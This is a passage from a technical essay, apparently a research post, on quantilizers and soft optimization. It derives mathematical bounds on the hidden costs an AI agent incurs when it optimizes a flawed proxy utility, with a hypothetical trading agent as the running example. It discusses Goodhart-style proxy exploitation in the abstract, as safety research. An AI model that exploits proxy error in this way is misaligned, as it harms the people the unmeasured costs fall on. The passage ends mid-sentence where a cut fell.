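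Although unknown costs are non-negative, the same argument works for upper limits because it needs extreme values in only one direction. A valid 95% upper limit on the mean cost must be infinite at least 95% of the time. Lower limits are still possible because, if the mean cost is at most k, Markov's inequality implies that the average recorded cost exceeds 20k at most 5% of the time. Recorded costs can therefore give strong evidence against an assumed k, but they can't establish k without further assumptions. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops tests for non-negative data that allow infinite variance, and contrasts them with methods that assume a known upper limit, a variance or a tail condition.

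*Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) describes one way around the theorem, which is to assume that all values lie in a known finite range. Suppose that no action can cost more than b = 1,000,000, and that all 10,000 recorded costs are zero. Hoeffding's interval extends b√(log 40/(2n)) on either side of the average, so it puts the mean cost below about 13,600. The 3/n rule gives a much tighter bound. It puts the probability of any cost below 0.0003, so the base mean cost is below 300 and the 0.01-quantilizer's mean cost is below 30,000. Supporting a bound of k = 1 on the base mean cost would take 3b = 3 million decisions, all with zero cost.

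Hoeffding's interval is wide because it allows for the largest variance possible in the range. Empirical Bernstein intervals also need a known range, but they use the variance in the data, so they are narrower when recorded costs barely vary. According to the 2025 paper, substituting the sample variance into a formula meant for the true variance does not always give a valid interval.

An upper limit on severity is not much use by itself. Ohnishi and Honorio list a bound for functions between 0 and 1 that adds the mean to the *total variation distance*, which is half the average of |w − 1| under γ. For costs up to b it becomes

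$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\le\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]+b\cdot\mathrm{TV}(Q\|\gamma).$$

A 0.01-quantilizer has a total variation distance of 0.99 from its base distribution. If the maximum cost b is one million and the mean cost under the base distribution is 1, the total variation bound is 990,001, barely below the maximum, whereas the 1/q bound is 100.

Carey's argument about teachers, which the post *When to use quantilization* puts in terms of mistakes that teachers often make themselves, is a reason to think that omitted failures are infrequent under γ. That isn't enough to justify a value of k when the harms are unknown, because people could easily forget to mention a mistake they make once in a million decisions, and its contribution to the mean cost also depends on its severity. The size of the trading agent's account limits what the firm can lose directly, but not the damage that a crash does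 to everyone else.

### Higher moments are harder to check

A hidden event of cost b and probability π adds πb to the mean cost, πb² to the second moment and π(e^(λb) − 1) to the exponential moment. For each moment, the next table shows how many decisions without the event are needed to rule out, with 95% confidence, that the event adds more than 1 to that moment. The table uses λ = 0.5, at which the KL bound for the exponential cost is 10.6 instead of 7.64.

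| Cost of the hidden event | Mean | Second moment | Exponential moment, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 442 |
| 100 | 300 | 30,000 | 1.6 × 10²² |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000,000 | 4 × 10²¹⁷ |

You can check an exponential moment by sampling only if the cost has a low maximum or λ is very small. But a very small λ makes the KL bound large.

Estimates from a record can also mislead. For the agent with everyday exponential losses and a one-in-a-million catastrophe, a record of 10,000 decisions has a 99% chance of containing no catastrophe, in which case the costs would look exponential. Designers who fitted an exponential distribution with mean 1 would calculate a KL bound of 7.64, a second-moment bound of 14.1 and a max-divergence bound of 100. All three are too low, because the worst-case expected cost is 105.6. That is 6% above the max-divergence figure and about 14 times the KL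 figure. The catastrophe doubles the mean cost, so the correct max-divergence bound is 200. The correct second-moment bound is about 10,000, and the correct KL bound is more than 381,000.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues start with bounded losses and weaken the assumption to sub-Gaussian losses, then to *subexponential* ones, whose tails fall at least as fast as an exponential, and then to losses with only some finite moments. Each condition implies the next, but not the reverse. For example, a lognormal distribution has finite moments of every order but isn't subexponential, because its exponential moment is infinite for every positive λ. A Pareto distribution with tail index 3 has a finite variance but an infinite third moment.

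Some costs have tails heavier than exponential but lighter than a power law, with the chance of exceeding t falling like exp(−t^θ) for some θ below 1. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies such tails in the rewards used to train language models. In one example, a rule selects the largest of n draws with a probability proportional to 1/log n and otherwise selects one at random. As n grows, a KL-based measure of how much the choice depends on the draws stays bounded, but the mean of the selected draw goes to infinity. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that bounding the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the mean reward bounded.

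Suppose the chance that the cost exceeds t is exp(−√t). The mean cost is then 2, and the KL bound is infinite. For the 0.01-quantilizer, the max-divergence bound is 200, the second-moment bound is 49.0, and the third-moment bound, which corresponds to order 1.5, is 41.6. The conditional value at risk is 32.4. Designers who are confident that the cost has this kind of tail can therefore get a much tighter bound from finite orders than from max-divergence, even though they can't use KL.

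That confidence usually has to come from knowing how the harm arises. Suppose an action can cause up to 100 separate losses of 1 each, and each occurs independently with a base probability of 0.01. The mean total is 1. By Hoeffding's lemma each loss is sub-Gaussian with σ = 0.5, so the total is sub-Gaussian with σ = 5, and the KL bound for a 0.01-quantilizer is 1 + 5 × 3.03 = 16.2. Now suppose a single fault causes all 100 losses together. The base probability of each loss and the mean total are unchanged, but actions with a total probability of 0.01 under γ now cost 100 each. If those actions have the highest scores, the quantilizer always takes one of them, and its expected cost is 100.

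## Which policy is best under each assumption about cost

Designers can use these bounds to choose a policy as well as to check one. Suppose they can describe a class 𝒞 of costs that they consider possible. They then want the policy with the highest proxy utility minus expected cost in the worst case:

$$\max_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[U]-\sup_{c\in\mathcal C}\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\Big\}.$$

This is a game in which the designers choose Q, and then an adversary who sees Q picks the cost function. Randomizing can help because the agent draws its action only after the adversary has chosen. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that common penalties in reinforcement learning for moving away from a reference policy are equivalent to games of this kind.

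### A limit on the mean cost

If designers know only that the cost is non-negative and has a mean of at most k under γ, a policy's worst-case expected cost is k·exp(D∞), or k times the largest density ratio. Designers can then find the best policy for each cap on the density ratio and choose the cap afterwards.

With a cap of 1/q, no action can have a probability above γ(a)/q. The natural solution is to give the highest-scoring action that much, then the next highest, until the total reaches 1. This is the q-quantilizer. To prove that it is optimal, write Q_q for the quantilizer, M for its threshold and Q for any other policy that respects the cap. Both policies' probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting M from every utility leaves the difference between their means unchanged:

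$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U]-\mathbb{E}_Q[U]=\sum_a\big(Q_q(a)-Q(a)\big)\big(U(a)-M\big)\ge 0.$$

No term in the sum is negative. The quantilizer gives each action above M the most probability the cap allows, so both factors are at least zero. It gives actions below M zero probability, so neither factor is positive.

The second step is to choose q. On a continuous range of actions without ties, let u(s) be the utility that a fraction s of γ exceeds. The quantilizer's guaranteed value is

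$$\frac{1}{q}\Big(\int_0^q u(s)\,ds-k\Big).$$

Raising q slightly adds actions with utility u(q), which increases this value if u(q) is above it and decreases it otherwise. At the best q, the utility at the edge of the chosen set therefore equals the guaranteed value. Calling that number τ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\max(0,\,U-\tau)\big]=k.$$

The designers should lower τ until the average excess of utility above τ, under γ, equals k, and then sample from the actions whose utility is above τ. This guarantees an expected U − c of at least τ.

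No policy has a better guarantee. The adversary can choose the cost c = max(0, U − τ), which has mean k under γ. Subtracting this cost lowers every utility above τ to τ, so every policy's expected U − c is at most τ.

For example, let U be uniform between 0 and 1 under γ, and let k = 0.02. The average excess above τ is (1 − τ)²/2, and setting this equal to k gives τ = 0.8 and q = √(2k) = 0.2. The quantilizer's mean utility is 0.9 and its worst-case expected cost is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1, so it guarantees an expected utility net of cost of 0.8. Imitating γ guarantees only 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48.

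The best q also depends on how fast utility rises near the top. If U has an exponential distribution with mean 1 under γ, the average excess above τ is exp(−τ), which is also the fraction of γ above τ. The best q is then k, or 0.02, and the guaranteed value is log 50, or about 3.91. The long upper tail makes it worth accepting a worst expected cost of 1, ten times as high as in the uniform case.

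### Imitating, maximizing or doing nothing

The same equation for τ works for a finite list of actions. The next table shows the results for the trading agent, with utilities and costs again in thousands of dollars.

| Mean cost bound k | Best q | Actions taken | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0.01 | A | 100 − 100k |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.05 | A, B | 60 − 20k |
| 2 to 3.5 | 0.15 | A to C | 33.3 − 6.7k |
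| 3.5 to 5.5 | 0.40 | A to D | 18.8 − 2.5k |
| 5.5 to 9 | 0.70 | A to E | 12.9 − 1.4k |

At k = 1, the 0.05-quantilizer is the best policy and guarantees 40. The worst cost is 60 on A and 10 on B, which reduces the value of both to 40. As q increases through an action's share of γ, the guaranteed value is always highest at one end of that range or constant across it, so there is always a best q that doesn't split an action.

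Always taking A is best for small k because its worst expected cost is only 100k. But on a continuous range, if k is positive and the mean utility under γ is finite, the guaranteed value falls without limit as q approaches zero.

Imitation is best when τ is at or below the lowest utility, because then nothing is worth removing from γ. This happens when k is at least the mean utility under γ minus the lowest utility. Designers may also be able to choose not to run the agent, which they know to be worth 0. Not running it is better whenever τ is negative, or equivalently whenever k exceeds the mean of max(0, U) under γ.

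These conditions depend on where zero lies on the utility scale. If U is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, the best policy is a quantilizer for k below 0.5, imitation for k between 0.5 and 1, and doing nothing for k above 1. If U is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, imitation is never better than doing nothing, and quantilizing is better only for k below 0.125. For the trading agent, doing nothing becomes best at k = 9. Taylor also allowed the agent to act only some of the time, and found that it should either always act or never act.

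### The cost as an error in the proxy

Taylor also interprets c as the amount by which the proxy utility U overestimates the true utility V. Designers then assume that the proxy is accurate on average for the actions people usually take, so that the mean of |U − V| under γ is at most k. This allows V to exceed U for some actions, but in the worst case it never does, because an adversary would not use any of the allowed error to make an action better than it looks. In that case c = U − V is a non-negative cost with mean at most k under γ, so the optimal policy is the same quantilizer.

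The absolute value matters because, if designers limited only the average of U − V, large overestimates could cancel large underestimates. Carey shows that no quantilizer with q below 1 would then have a guarantee.

This interpretation gives designers a way to choose q. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a 2023 post, objects that people usually do not know the cost function or how much cost is too much. It proposes instead measuring how well the learned proxy predicts true utility on held-out examples from γ, then using a statistical inequality to turn the average error into an upper limit on the mean error. Its true utilities lie between 0 and 1, which provides the limit on severity needed to estimate the mean.

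Such limits can be much too high. The post mentions a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of an image classifier whose true error was about 1.8%. Suppose designers in the uniform example had a limit nine times too high, k = 0.18 instead of 0.02. They would set q to 0.6, and the worst-case expected U − c would be 0.7 − 0.02/0.6 ≈ 0.67 instead of 0.8. A limit that is too low does more damage. If they believed k was 0.02 and set q to 0.2, but the mean cost was actually 0.18, the worst case would be 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, whereas q = 0.6 would have guaranteed 0.4.

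### A limit on the exponential moment

Suppose designers can instead limit the annealed expectation (1/λ) log E_γ[exp(λc)] to some number κ, for one particular λ. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, the worst expected cost is at most KL(Q‖γ)/λ + κ. The same formula with h = λU gives the best policy for this penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U]-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\gamma)}{\lambda}-\kappa\;\le\;\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[e^{\lambda U}\big]-\kappa,\qquad\text{with equality for } Q(a)\propto\gamma(a)\,e^{\lambda U(a)}.$$

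This is the Gibbs policy. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives it as the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective behind many methods for fine-tuning language models. A weaker penalty corresponds to a larger λ, and so to a stronger assumption about hidden costs.

The constant κ does not affect which policy is best, but the guarantee needs it. Without κ, the penalty would cover only costs for which E_γ[exp(λc)] is at most 1. A non-negative cost meets that condition only if it is zero on every action with positive base probability, because a positive cost on any such action would raise the average above 1.

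The worst case also includes negative costs, because Brekelmans and colleagues let the adversary raise or lower rewards by any amount. Against the Gibbs policy, the worst-case cost of each action is its utility U minus the guaranteed value, which leaves every action worth the same. Actions with a utility below the guaranteed value therefore have negative costs, which lower the exponential moment and let the adversary put more cost on the other actions. If real costs are non-negative, KL/λ + κ is still a valid upper bound on the expected cost, but it can be higher than the true worst case.

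For non-negative costs, the best policy is a Gibbs policy with its lower end removed. Choose τ so that the cost c\* = max(0, U − τ) has an annealed expectation of exactly κ. As before, this cost prevents any policy from guaranteeing more than τ. Now let w be proportional to exp(λU) above τ and zero below. The exponential curve lies above its tangents, so for any other cost c in the class

$$e^{\lambda c}-e^{\lambda c^*}\ge\lambda e^{\lambda c^*}(c-c^*).$$

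Above τ, the right side is proportional to w(c − c\*). Below τ, w and c\* are zero and the left side cannot be negative. Averaging under γ shows that the expected cost of c is no higher than that of c\*, so the policy guarantees τ.

In the uniform example, suppose costs are exponentially distributed under γ with mean 0.02. At λ = 40, κ is 0.0402 and the ordinary Gibbs policy guarantees 0.868. Removing the actions at its lower end raises this only to 0.872, because the policy rarely takes them.

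### A limit on the p-th moment

In an intermediate case, designers know that the p-norm of the cost, (E_γ[c^p])^(1/p), is at most K for some p > 1. Hölder's inequality then gives a penalty of K times the α-norm of the density ratio w, where α = p/(p − 1). This penalty is exact even when costs must be non-negative, because a non-negative cost proportional to w^(α−1) attains it.

Once again the adversary can choose c\* = max(0, U − τ), with τ now set so that the p-norm of c\* equals K. No policy can then guarantee more than τ. A policy that does guarantee τ must take only actions with utility of at least τ, and c\* must be its worst cost. The density ratio is therefore proportional to that cost raised to the power p − 1:

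$$w(a)\;\propto\;\max\big(0,\,U(a)-\tau\big)^{p-1},\qquad \mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\max(0,\,U-\tau)^p\big]=K^p.$$

Above the threshold, the density ratio rises from zero linearly at p = 2 and quadratically at p = 3. As p falls to 1, the exponent p − 1 goes to zero, the density ratio becomes flat above the threshold, and the policy becomes a quantilizer.

Nguyen and Westerhout (2026), in *Closed-form solutions to some generalized variational inference problems*, find the same truncated power laws, with exponent 1/(α − 1) = p − 1, for two related penalties. One is a multiple of E_γ[w^α] plus a constant, and the other is the Rényi divergence, which is proportional to the logarithm of the α-norm. Neither penalty is the α-norm itself, but all three increase with E_γ[w^α], so each optimal policy has the highest mean utility possible for its value of that moment. The truncation threshold depends on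 the penalty and its strength.

The general solution covers penalties of the form E_γ[f(w)], where f is strictly convex and differentiable and its slope f′ grows without limit. The density ratio w is the inverse function of f′ applied to a shifted and rescaled utility, with negative values replaced by zero. For the KL divergence, f′ is logarithmic, so the ratio is exponential. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), on training language models from human feedback, uses the version without the replacement by zero. It requires f′ to be undefined at zero, which rules out penalties that would give some actions zero probability. The quantilizer needs its own proof because a cap on w has no such f. The penalty would be flat up to the cap and infinite beyond it.

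The next table compares the best policies for uniform utility when costs under γ are exponentially distributed with mean 0.02. In each row, designers know only the stated moment. The last column gives each policy's guarantee if the mean is right but the distribution is not exponential.

| Known moment | Density ratio | Mean U | Largest w | Guaranteed value | Guaranteed by the mean alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
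| Mean | Flat above 0.800 | 0.900 | 5.0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Second | Linear above 0.866 | 0.955 | 14.9 | 0.866 | 0.657 |
| Fourth | Cubic above 0.886 | 0.977 | 35.1 | 0.886 | 0.275 |
| Exponential, λ = 40 | Gibbs | 0.975 | 40.0 | 0.868 | 0.175 |

Knowing the fourth moment raises the guarantee by 0.086 over knowing the mean. But if designers are wrong about that moment, the policy they chose could have an expected U − c of only 0.275. The quantilizer gives up some utility to avoid depending on the higher moments.

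### What other policies guarantee when only the mean is known

Designers often use a policy that is easier to build than a quantilizer. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* compares the two by defining an equivalent of q for the other policy. If that policy multiplies γ by a non-negative weight L(a) and rescales, its equivalent of q is the mean of L under γ divided by the largest L. This is the reciprocal of the policy's largest density ratio relative to γ, so the 1/q bound still applies.

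For best-of-n, the factor is at most n, as before. This holds no matter how the agent chooses among its samples, because the cost of the chosen action is at most the sum of the costs of all n samples.

The factor can be smaller than n when actions have positive probability. Beirami and colleagues show that, without ties, the probability that best-of-n takes action a is

$$Q(a)=F(a)^n-F^-(a)^n,$$

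where F(a) is the base probability of scoring at most U(a), and F⁻(a) of scoring strictly less. If the top action has base probability ε, its density ratio is (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε, which is below both n and 1/ε. With two equally likely actions, best-of-10 has a factor of just under 2. For the trading agent, best-of-10 takes action A 9.6% of the time and has a factor of 9.56. Its mean utility is 34.8, compared with 40 for the 0.1-quantilizer.

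On a continuous range, the factor for best-of-n is exactly n. Mroueh bounds the Rényi divergence of best-of-n by log(nᵅ/(α(n − 1) + 1))/(α − 1), which goes to log n as α goes to infinity. With utility uniform on [0, 1], best-of-10 has a mean utility of 10/11, or about 0.909, while the 0.1-quantilizer has a mean of 0.95 and the same factor of 10. Best-of-10 has the lower mean because it reaches a ratio of 10 only at the very top and puts some probability on actions outside the top tenth.

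Drawing more samples removes most of this disadvantage. Suppose the agent draws 100 actions instead of ten and picks one at random from the ten that score best. Its expected cost is at most a tenth of the sum of all 100 costs, so the factor is still ten, but its mean utility with uniform scores rises to 0.946.

A Gibbs policy with w proportional to exp(βU) has a largest density ratio of

$$\max_a w(a)=\frac{e^{\beta\max U}}{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[e^{\beta U}]}\le e^{\beta R},$$

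where R is the difference between the highest and lowest utilities. The bound exp(βR) is close to the true ratio only if γ puts nearly all its probability near the lowest utility. With uniform utility and β = 11, exp(βR) is about 60,000, but the largest ratio is 11.

The Gibbs policy does worse in the trading agent example. At β = 0.05, it takes action A 44% of the time, so its factor is 44, compared with 20 for the 0.05-quantilizer. Its mean utility is lower (55 compared with 60) and its hidden cost is higher (31.9 compared with 18). Yet its KL divergence is only 1.55, about half that of the quantilizer.

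If utility has no upper limit, a Gibbs policy may have no finite factor. Suppose U is exponential with mean 1 under γ and β = 0.5. Under the Gibbs policy, U is then exponential with mean 2, and the density ratio, 0.5·exp(U/2), grows without limit. If U follows a power law, the Gibbs policy does not exist, because exp(βU) has an infinite mean under γ. A quantilizer avoids both problems because it uses U only to rank actions. Mroueh notes that most reward models for language models end in a linear layer and so have no maximum score. Capping the score before applying the exponential would give the Gibbs policy a finite factor.

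The next table compares four policies that all have a mean utility of 0.909 when utility is uniform.

| | Largest w | Chi-squared divergence | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.182 | 5.5 | 4.50 | 1.705 |
| Linear ratio above 0.727 | 7.3 | 3.89 | 1.492 |
| Best-of-10 | 10.0 | 4.26 | 1.403 |
| Gibbs policy, β = 11 | 11.0 | 4.50 | 1.398 |

The quantilizer has the smallest maximum probability ratio relative to the base distribution, the linear policy has the smallest chi-squared divergence, and the Gibbs policy has the smallest KL divergence. Best-of-10 nearly matches the Gibbs policy on KL divergence, but when only the mean cost under the base distribution is known, its upper bound on expected cost is almost twice the quantilizer's.

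### Why a quantilizer keeps its top actions

If high scores are suspicious, the highest should be the most suspicious. The LessWrong question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* asks why an agent should not sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or take the action at the 99th.

When designers know only the mean cost, cutting off the top actions raises the cost bound and lowers expected utility. The band from the 90th to the 99th percentile contains 9% of γ, so the bound is 11.1 times the mean cost under γ, instead of 10 times for the full top 10%. With uniform utility, expected utility is 0.945 instead of 0.95. Knowing the mean cost gives no reason to think the top 1% of actions are more likely to be harmful than those in the band, and an adversary could put all the cost in the band. Taking only the action at the 99th percentile makes the cost bound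 even worse, because on a continuous range its density ratio to γ is infinite.

Discarding the actions with the highest proxy scores becomes optimal if designers have reason to expect the proxy's error to grow faster than the proxy. Suppose they can estimate an expected error b(a) for each action, and the remaining cost is non-negative with a mean of at most k. The earlier proof then applies with U − b in place of U, so the best policy is a quantilizer that ranks actions by U − b. If b rises faster than U near the top, the actions with the highest U move down the ranking.

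For example, let the proxy utility U be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the expected error b be 0 up to U = 0.9 and 5(U − 0.9) above that. Then U − b peaks at U = 0.9 and falls to 0.5 at U = 1. With k = 0.02, the best policy samples uniformly from actions with proxy utility between 0.721 and 0.945 and guarantees 0.721, compared with 0.675 for the ordinary 0.2-quantilizer.

Whether a higher proxy score means higher expected true utility depends on how the errors are distributed. *AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart*, from the 2023 AI Safety Camp research programme, calculated the expected true utility at each proxy score for several error distributions. In one family of distributions, it kept growing with the score unless the error's tail was both heavier than the true utility's and at least as heavy as an exponential's. In another example, the errors were normal, with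 a standard deviation drawn at random for each action. A very high score was then mostly evidence of a large standard deviation, and the expected true utility fell back towards its overall average. When errors came from several sources with different means, the expected true utility rose and fell repeatedly as the score increased, so some middling scores were also bad signs. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes similar results in which harder selection on a proxy reduces the expected value of the real goal once the error's tail is heavy enough.

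If designers knew these distributions exactly, they would have no reason to randomize. They could take the single action with the highest expected true utility, according to one answer to the LessWrong question. But that choice can be very sensitive to small mistakes about the distributions, especially the distribution of true utility, according to the same answer. Sampling from a band makes sense when designers can estimate part of the error and know only a limit on the average of the rest.

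*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* reaches a similar policy without subtracting an expected error. It replaces the proxy score with a learned probability distribution over each action's true utility, and assumes that the true utilities have reasonably high density under these distributions, on average under γ. Where the distribution is wide, the true utility could be far below its estimate without violating that assumption by much. In the post's numerical examples, the policy with the best worst case sometimes drops the highest-scoring actions because their estimates are too uncertain.

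## Costs of either sign and base distributions that are not safe

The 1/q bound assumes that the unknown cost c is never negative and that its mean under the base distribution γ is small. The first assumption can fail because actions may do good that the proxy utility U leaves out, and the second because the behaviour designers trust may be more harmful than it looks. If γ is a learned model of that behaviour, errors in the model can cause further harm.

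### Hidden benefits

Carey allows for negative costs in the *robust reward problem*, which has a set of actions, an explicit reward U, a distribution of human demonstrations and a set of possible implicit rewards I. True performance is U + I. The demonstrations are *k-adequate* if the mean of I under them is at least −k. If γ is the distribution of demonstrations and the cost c is −I, k-adequacy is the usual limit on the mean cost, except that c can be negative, which represents a hidden benefit. The policy with the best worst case depends on what else limits c.

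Suppose no hidden benefit is larger than some number C. Then c + C is never negative, and the 1/q bound applies to it:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]+C=\mathbb{E}_Q[c+C]\le\frac{k+C}{q},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\le\frac{k}{q}+\frac{1-q}{q}\,C.$$

In the worst case, every action but one has a benefit of C, so the remaining action can cost much more without raising the mean above k. A quantilizer is still the best policy, and the proof is much the same as for non-negative costs. Its guaranteed value is its mean utility − (k + C)/q + C, so the best q is the same as for non-negative costs with a mean of up to k + C. For the trading agent with k = 1, hidden benefits of up to $2,000 raise the best q from 0.05 to 0.15 and lower the guaranteed value from 40 to 15.3. If hidden benefits can reach $8,000, no quantilizer has a better guarantee than imitation.

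The answer changes if hidden benefits are unlimited but no action costs more than b. A maximizer then guarantees its utility minus b, and imitation guarantees the mean utility under γ minus k. A quantilizer usually excludes some actions that people take. If those actions have large hidden benefits, every action it keeps can cost b while the mean cost under γ stays at k. For example, if actions A to C each cost 70 and the other three each have a benefit of 11.2, the mean cost under γ is 1, but every action the 0.15-quantilizer can take costs 70. A quantilizer that excludes some of people's actions therefore guarantees only its mean utility minus b, which is never more than the maximizer guarantees.

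Carey's proof writes every other policy as a mixture λγ + (1 − λ)S, where λ is the policy's smallest density ratio. S leaves out at least one action that people take, so an adversary can put a cost of b on everything in S and offsetting benefits on the rest. The policy's worst case is then no better than a weighted average of the guarantees for imitating and maximizing. Carey's theorem is that no policy can beat either guarantee, but the proof shows only that no policy can beat the larger one, because a weighted average can exceed the smaller. This is still enough to conclude that designers should either imitate or maximize.

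The next table gives the trading agent's guaranteed values when the mean cost is at most 1.

| Other limits on the cost | Imitation | q = 0.15 | q = 0.05 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never below 0 | 8 | 26.7 | 40 | 0 |
| Never below −2 | 8 | 15.3 | 2 | −198 |
| Never above 70 | 8 | −36.7 | −10 | 30 |
| None | 8 | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The last row follows from a short proof. Any policy other than γ has some action a⁺ with a density ratio above 1 and some action a⁻ with a ratio below 1. For any positive t, let

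$$c(a^+)=\frac{t}{\gamma(a^+)},\qquad c(a^-)=-\frac{t}{\gamma(a^-)},$$

with zero cost on all other actions. The mean cost under γ is t − t = 0. Under the policy it is t·(w(a⁺) − w(a⁻)), which grows without limit as t does. (If γ never takes a⁺, the policy has no guarantee even for non-negative costs.) Even a policy that follows γ 99.9% of the time and otherwise takes action A can therefore have an arbitrarily high expected cost. Two of the three tasks in Carey's experiments have no limit on the hidden reward in either direction.

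### Bounds that allow either sign

Taylor's limit on the proxy's mean absolute error avoids this failure. The mean of |c| under γ is then at most k, and since |c| is never negative, the ordinary bound applies:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\le\mathbb{E}_Q|c|\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_\gamma|c|}{q}\le\frac{k}{q}.$$

The costs in Carey's proof have a mean absolute value of 2t, so t can be at most k/2. A slightly weaker condition is also enough. If the mean cost is at most k and hidden benefits average at most g under γ, then hidden costs alone average at most k + g. If we ignore the benefits the policy brings about, we get a bound of (k + g)/q on its expected cost, without having to limit the largest benefit.

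*Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information* (2026) states the Donsker–Varadhan inequality for any real-valued function, so the KL bound holds unchanged for costs of either sign. The variance bound, μ + χσ, also holds for either sign because it comes from a covariance.

Both bounds work because large benefits can't cancel large costs in their moments. In an ordinary mean, a benefit of a million cancels a cost of a million. But exp(λc) never falls below zero, so no benefit, however large, can reduce the exponential moment by much, and a large benefit increases the variance. If the trading agent has the cost in Carey's proof on A and the benefit on F, the standard deviation σ is 10.2t, and the variance bound for the 0.1-quantilizer is 25.9t, while its actual expected cost is 10t. Designers who know σ can therefore bound t, but a short record may not be enough to establish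 σ.

### Distant effects that cancel out

A limit on the mean absolute error doesn't help if that error is enormous. Taylor worried that it could be enormous even for ordinary behaviour. Small choices can change who meets whom and when, and so alter events far in the future. Perhaps most ordinary actions are therefore very good or very bad, with the good and bad effects roughly cancelling on average. A quantilizer might then preserve most of the harm without the benefit.

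For example, suppose half of all actions have distant effects with a cost of 1,000 and the other half have distant effects with a cost of −1,000. The mean cost under γ is zero if benefits offset harms, but 500 if designers count only harms. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the 1/q bound on expected harm is then 50,000, which is useless because no action costs more than 1,000.

The harm the quantilizer does depends on whether its score is related to these effects. The change in expected cost is ρχσ, where ρ is the correlation between the density ratio and the cost under γ. If ρ is zero, the distant effects still cancel. But χ is 9.95 for a flat 0.01-quantilizer, so a correlation of only 0.01 raises the expected cost from zero to about 100. This would happen if 55% of the actions the quantilizer keeps had bad distant effects, instead of 50%.

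The worry is therefore more serious for an agent that can predict distant effects and whose score depends on them, such as one scored on profit over several decades. An agent that scores trades by the next hour's profit is less likely to favour actions with bad distant effects, although its score could still correlate with them by chance. Only imitation has a guarantee in the model with unlimited costs and benefits, which Carey thinks is the right one for general autonomous tasks because people's actions can have complicated effects far into the future.

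### A maximizer with a few bits of output

Some critics object that a q-quantilizer is nearly equivalent to a maximizer that has to describe its strategy in log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and about 20 bits for q = 0.000001. They add that MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and was not satisfied with the idea.

Suppose a fixed pseudorandom generator lists strategies drawn from the base distribution. About one strategy in every 1/q is in the top fraction q, so a maximizer can specify one by its position in the list, which takes roughly log₂(1/q) bits. Conversely, suppose a strategy drawn from the base distribution matches any given n-bit description with probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. Then a quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well as the best strategy with an n-bit description.

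This second part assumes that strategies with short descriptions, including very harmful ones, are common under the base distribution. Such strategies could be much rarer in human behaviour. Each bit of selection at most doubles the probability of an event, so a harm with a probability of one in a trillion under γ has a probability of at most one in a million under a one-in-a-million quantilizer. A maximizer with 20 bits of output and no base distribution has no such limit.

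Suppose people use a joystick to make a robot brew coffee, and succeed half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer that imitates them does better than their average with only two bits of selection. If the base distribution γ were random motor commands instead, almost every action would be useless. The quantilizer would need a tiny q to make any coffee, and the 1/q bound would then allow almost any harm that random commands can cause. The guarantee covers only harms that are rare under γ, so the number of bits is not enough to judge whether a quantilizer is safe.

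### Learning the base distribution

Designers rarely have people's true distribution over actions. They usually have a model trained on examples of what people did. Write γ for the true behaviour and γ̂ for the model. A quantilizer built on the model limits Q(a)/γ̂(a) to 1/q, but the harm depends on Q(a)/γ(a), which is the product of Q(a)/γ̂(a) and γ̂(a)/γ(a). Taking the largest value of each ratio gives

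$$D_\infty(Q\|\gamma)\le D_\infty(Q\|\hat\gamma)+D_\infty(\hat\gamma\|\gamma).$$

If the model makes no action more than 1.5 times as likely as people do, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 15 times theirs. If the model gives action A, the market sell-off, a probability of 0.03 when people take it with probability 0.01, the quantilizer takes A 30% of the time, 30 times as often as people do. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) proves a similar inequality for Rényi divergences of every order above 1, in which the policy's divergence from γ is at most its divergence from the model plus the model's max-divergence from γ. The same bound holds for KL divergence.

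KL divergences alone don't add up in this way. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample. Suppose people never take some action, while the model and the policy both take it 1% of the time. The policy's KL divergence from the model is zero and people's divergence from the model is 0.01, but the policy's divergence from people is infinite.

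Measuring the model's KL divergence from people, instead of people's from the model, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose people take an action with probability 10⁻²⁰, the model with probability 0.001 and the policy with probability 0.1. The policy's divergence from the model is 0.37 and the model's divergence from people is 0.04, but the policy's divergence from people is 4.28. The model's overestimate adds little to its own divergence from people because the model rarely takes the action, but it adds much more to the policy's because the policy takes the action 100 times as often.

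Some families of distributions do not allow such large gaps. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, find the largest possible divergence between two normal distributions, given small limits on the divergences along a chain between them. In general, though, designers need to control more than the model's KL divergence. Applying the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to log(γ̂/γ), with the model as the reference, gives

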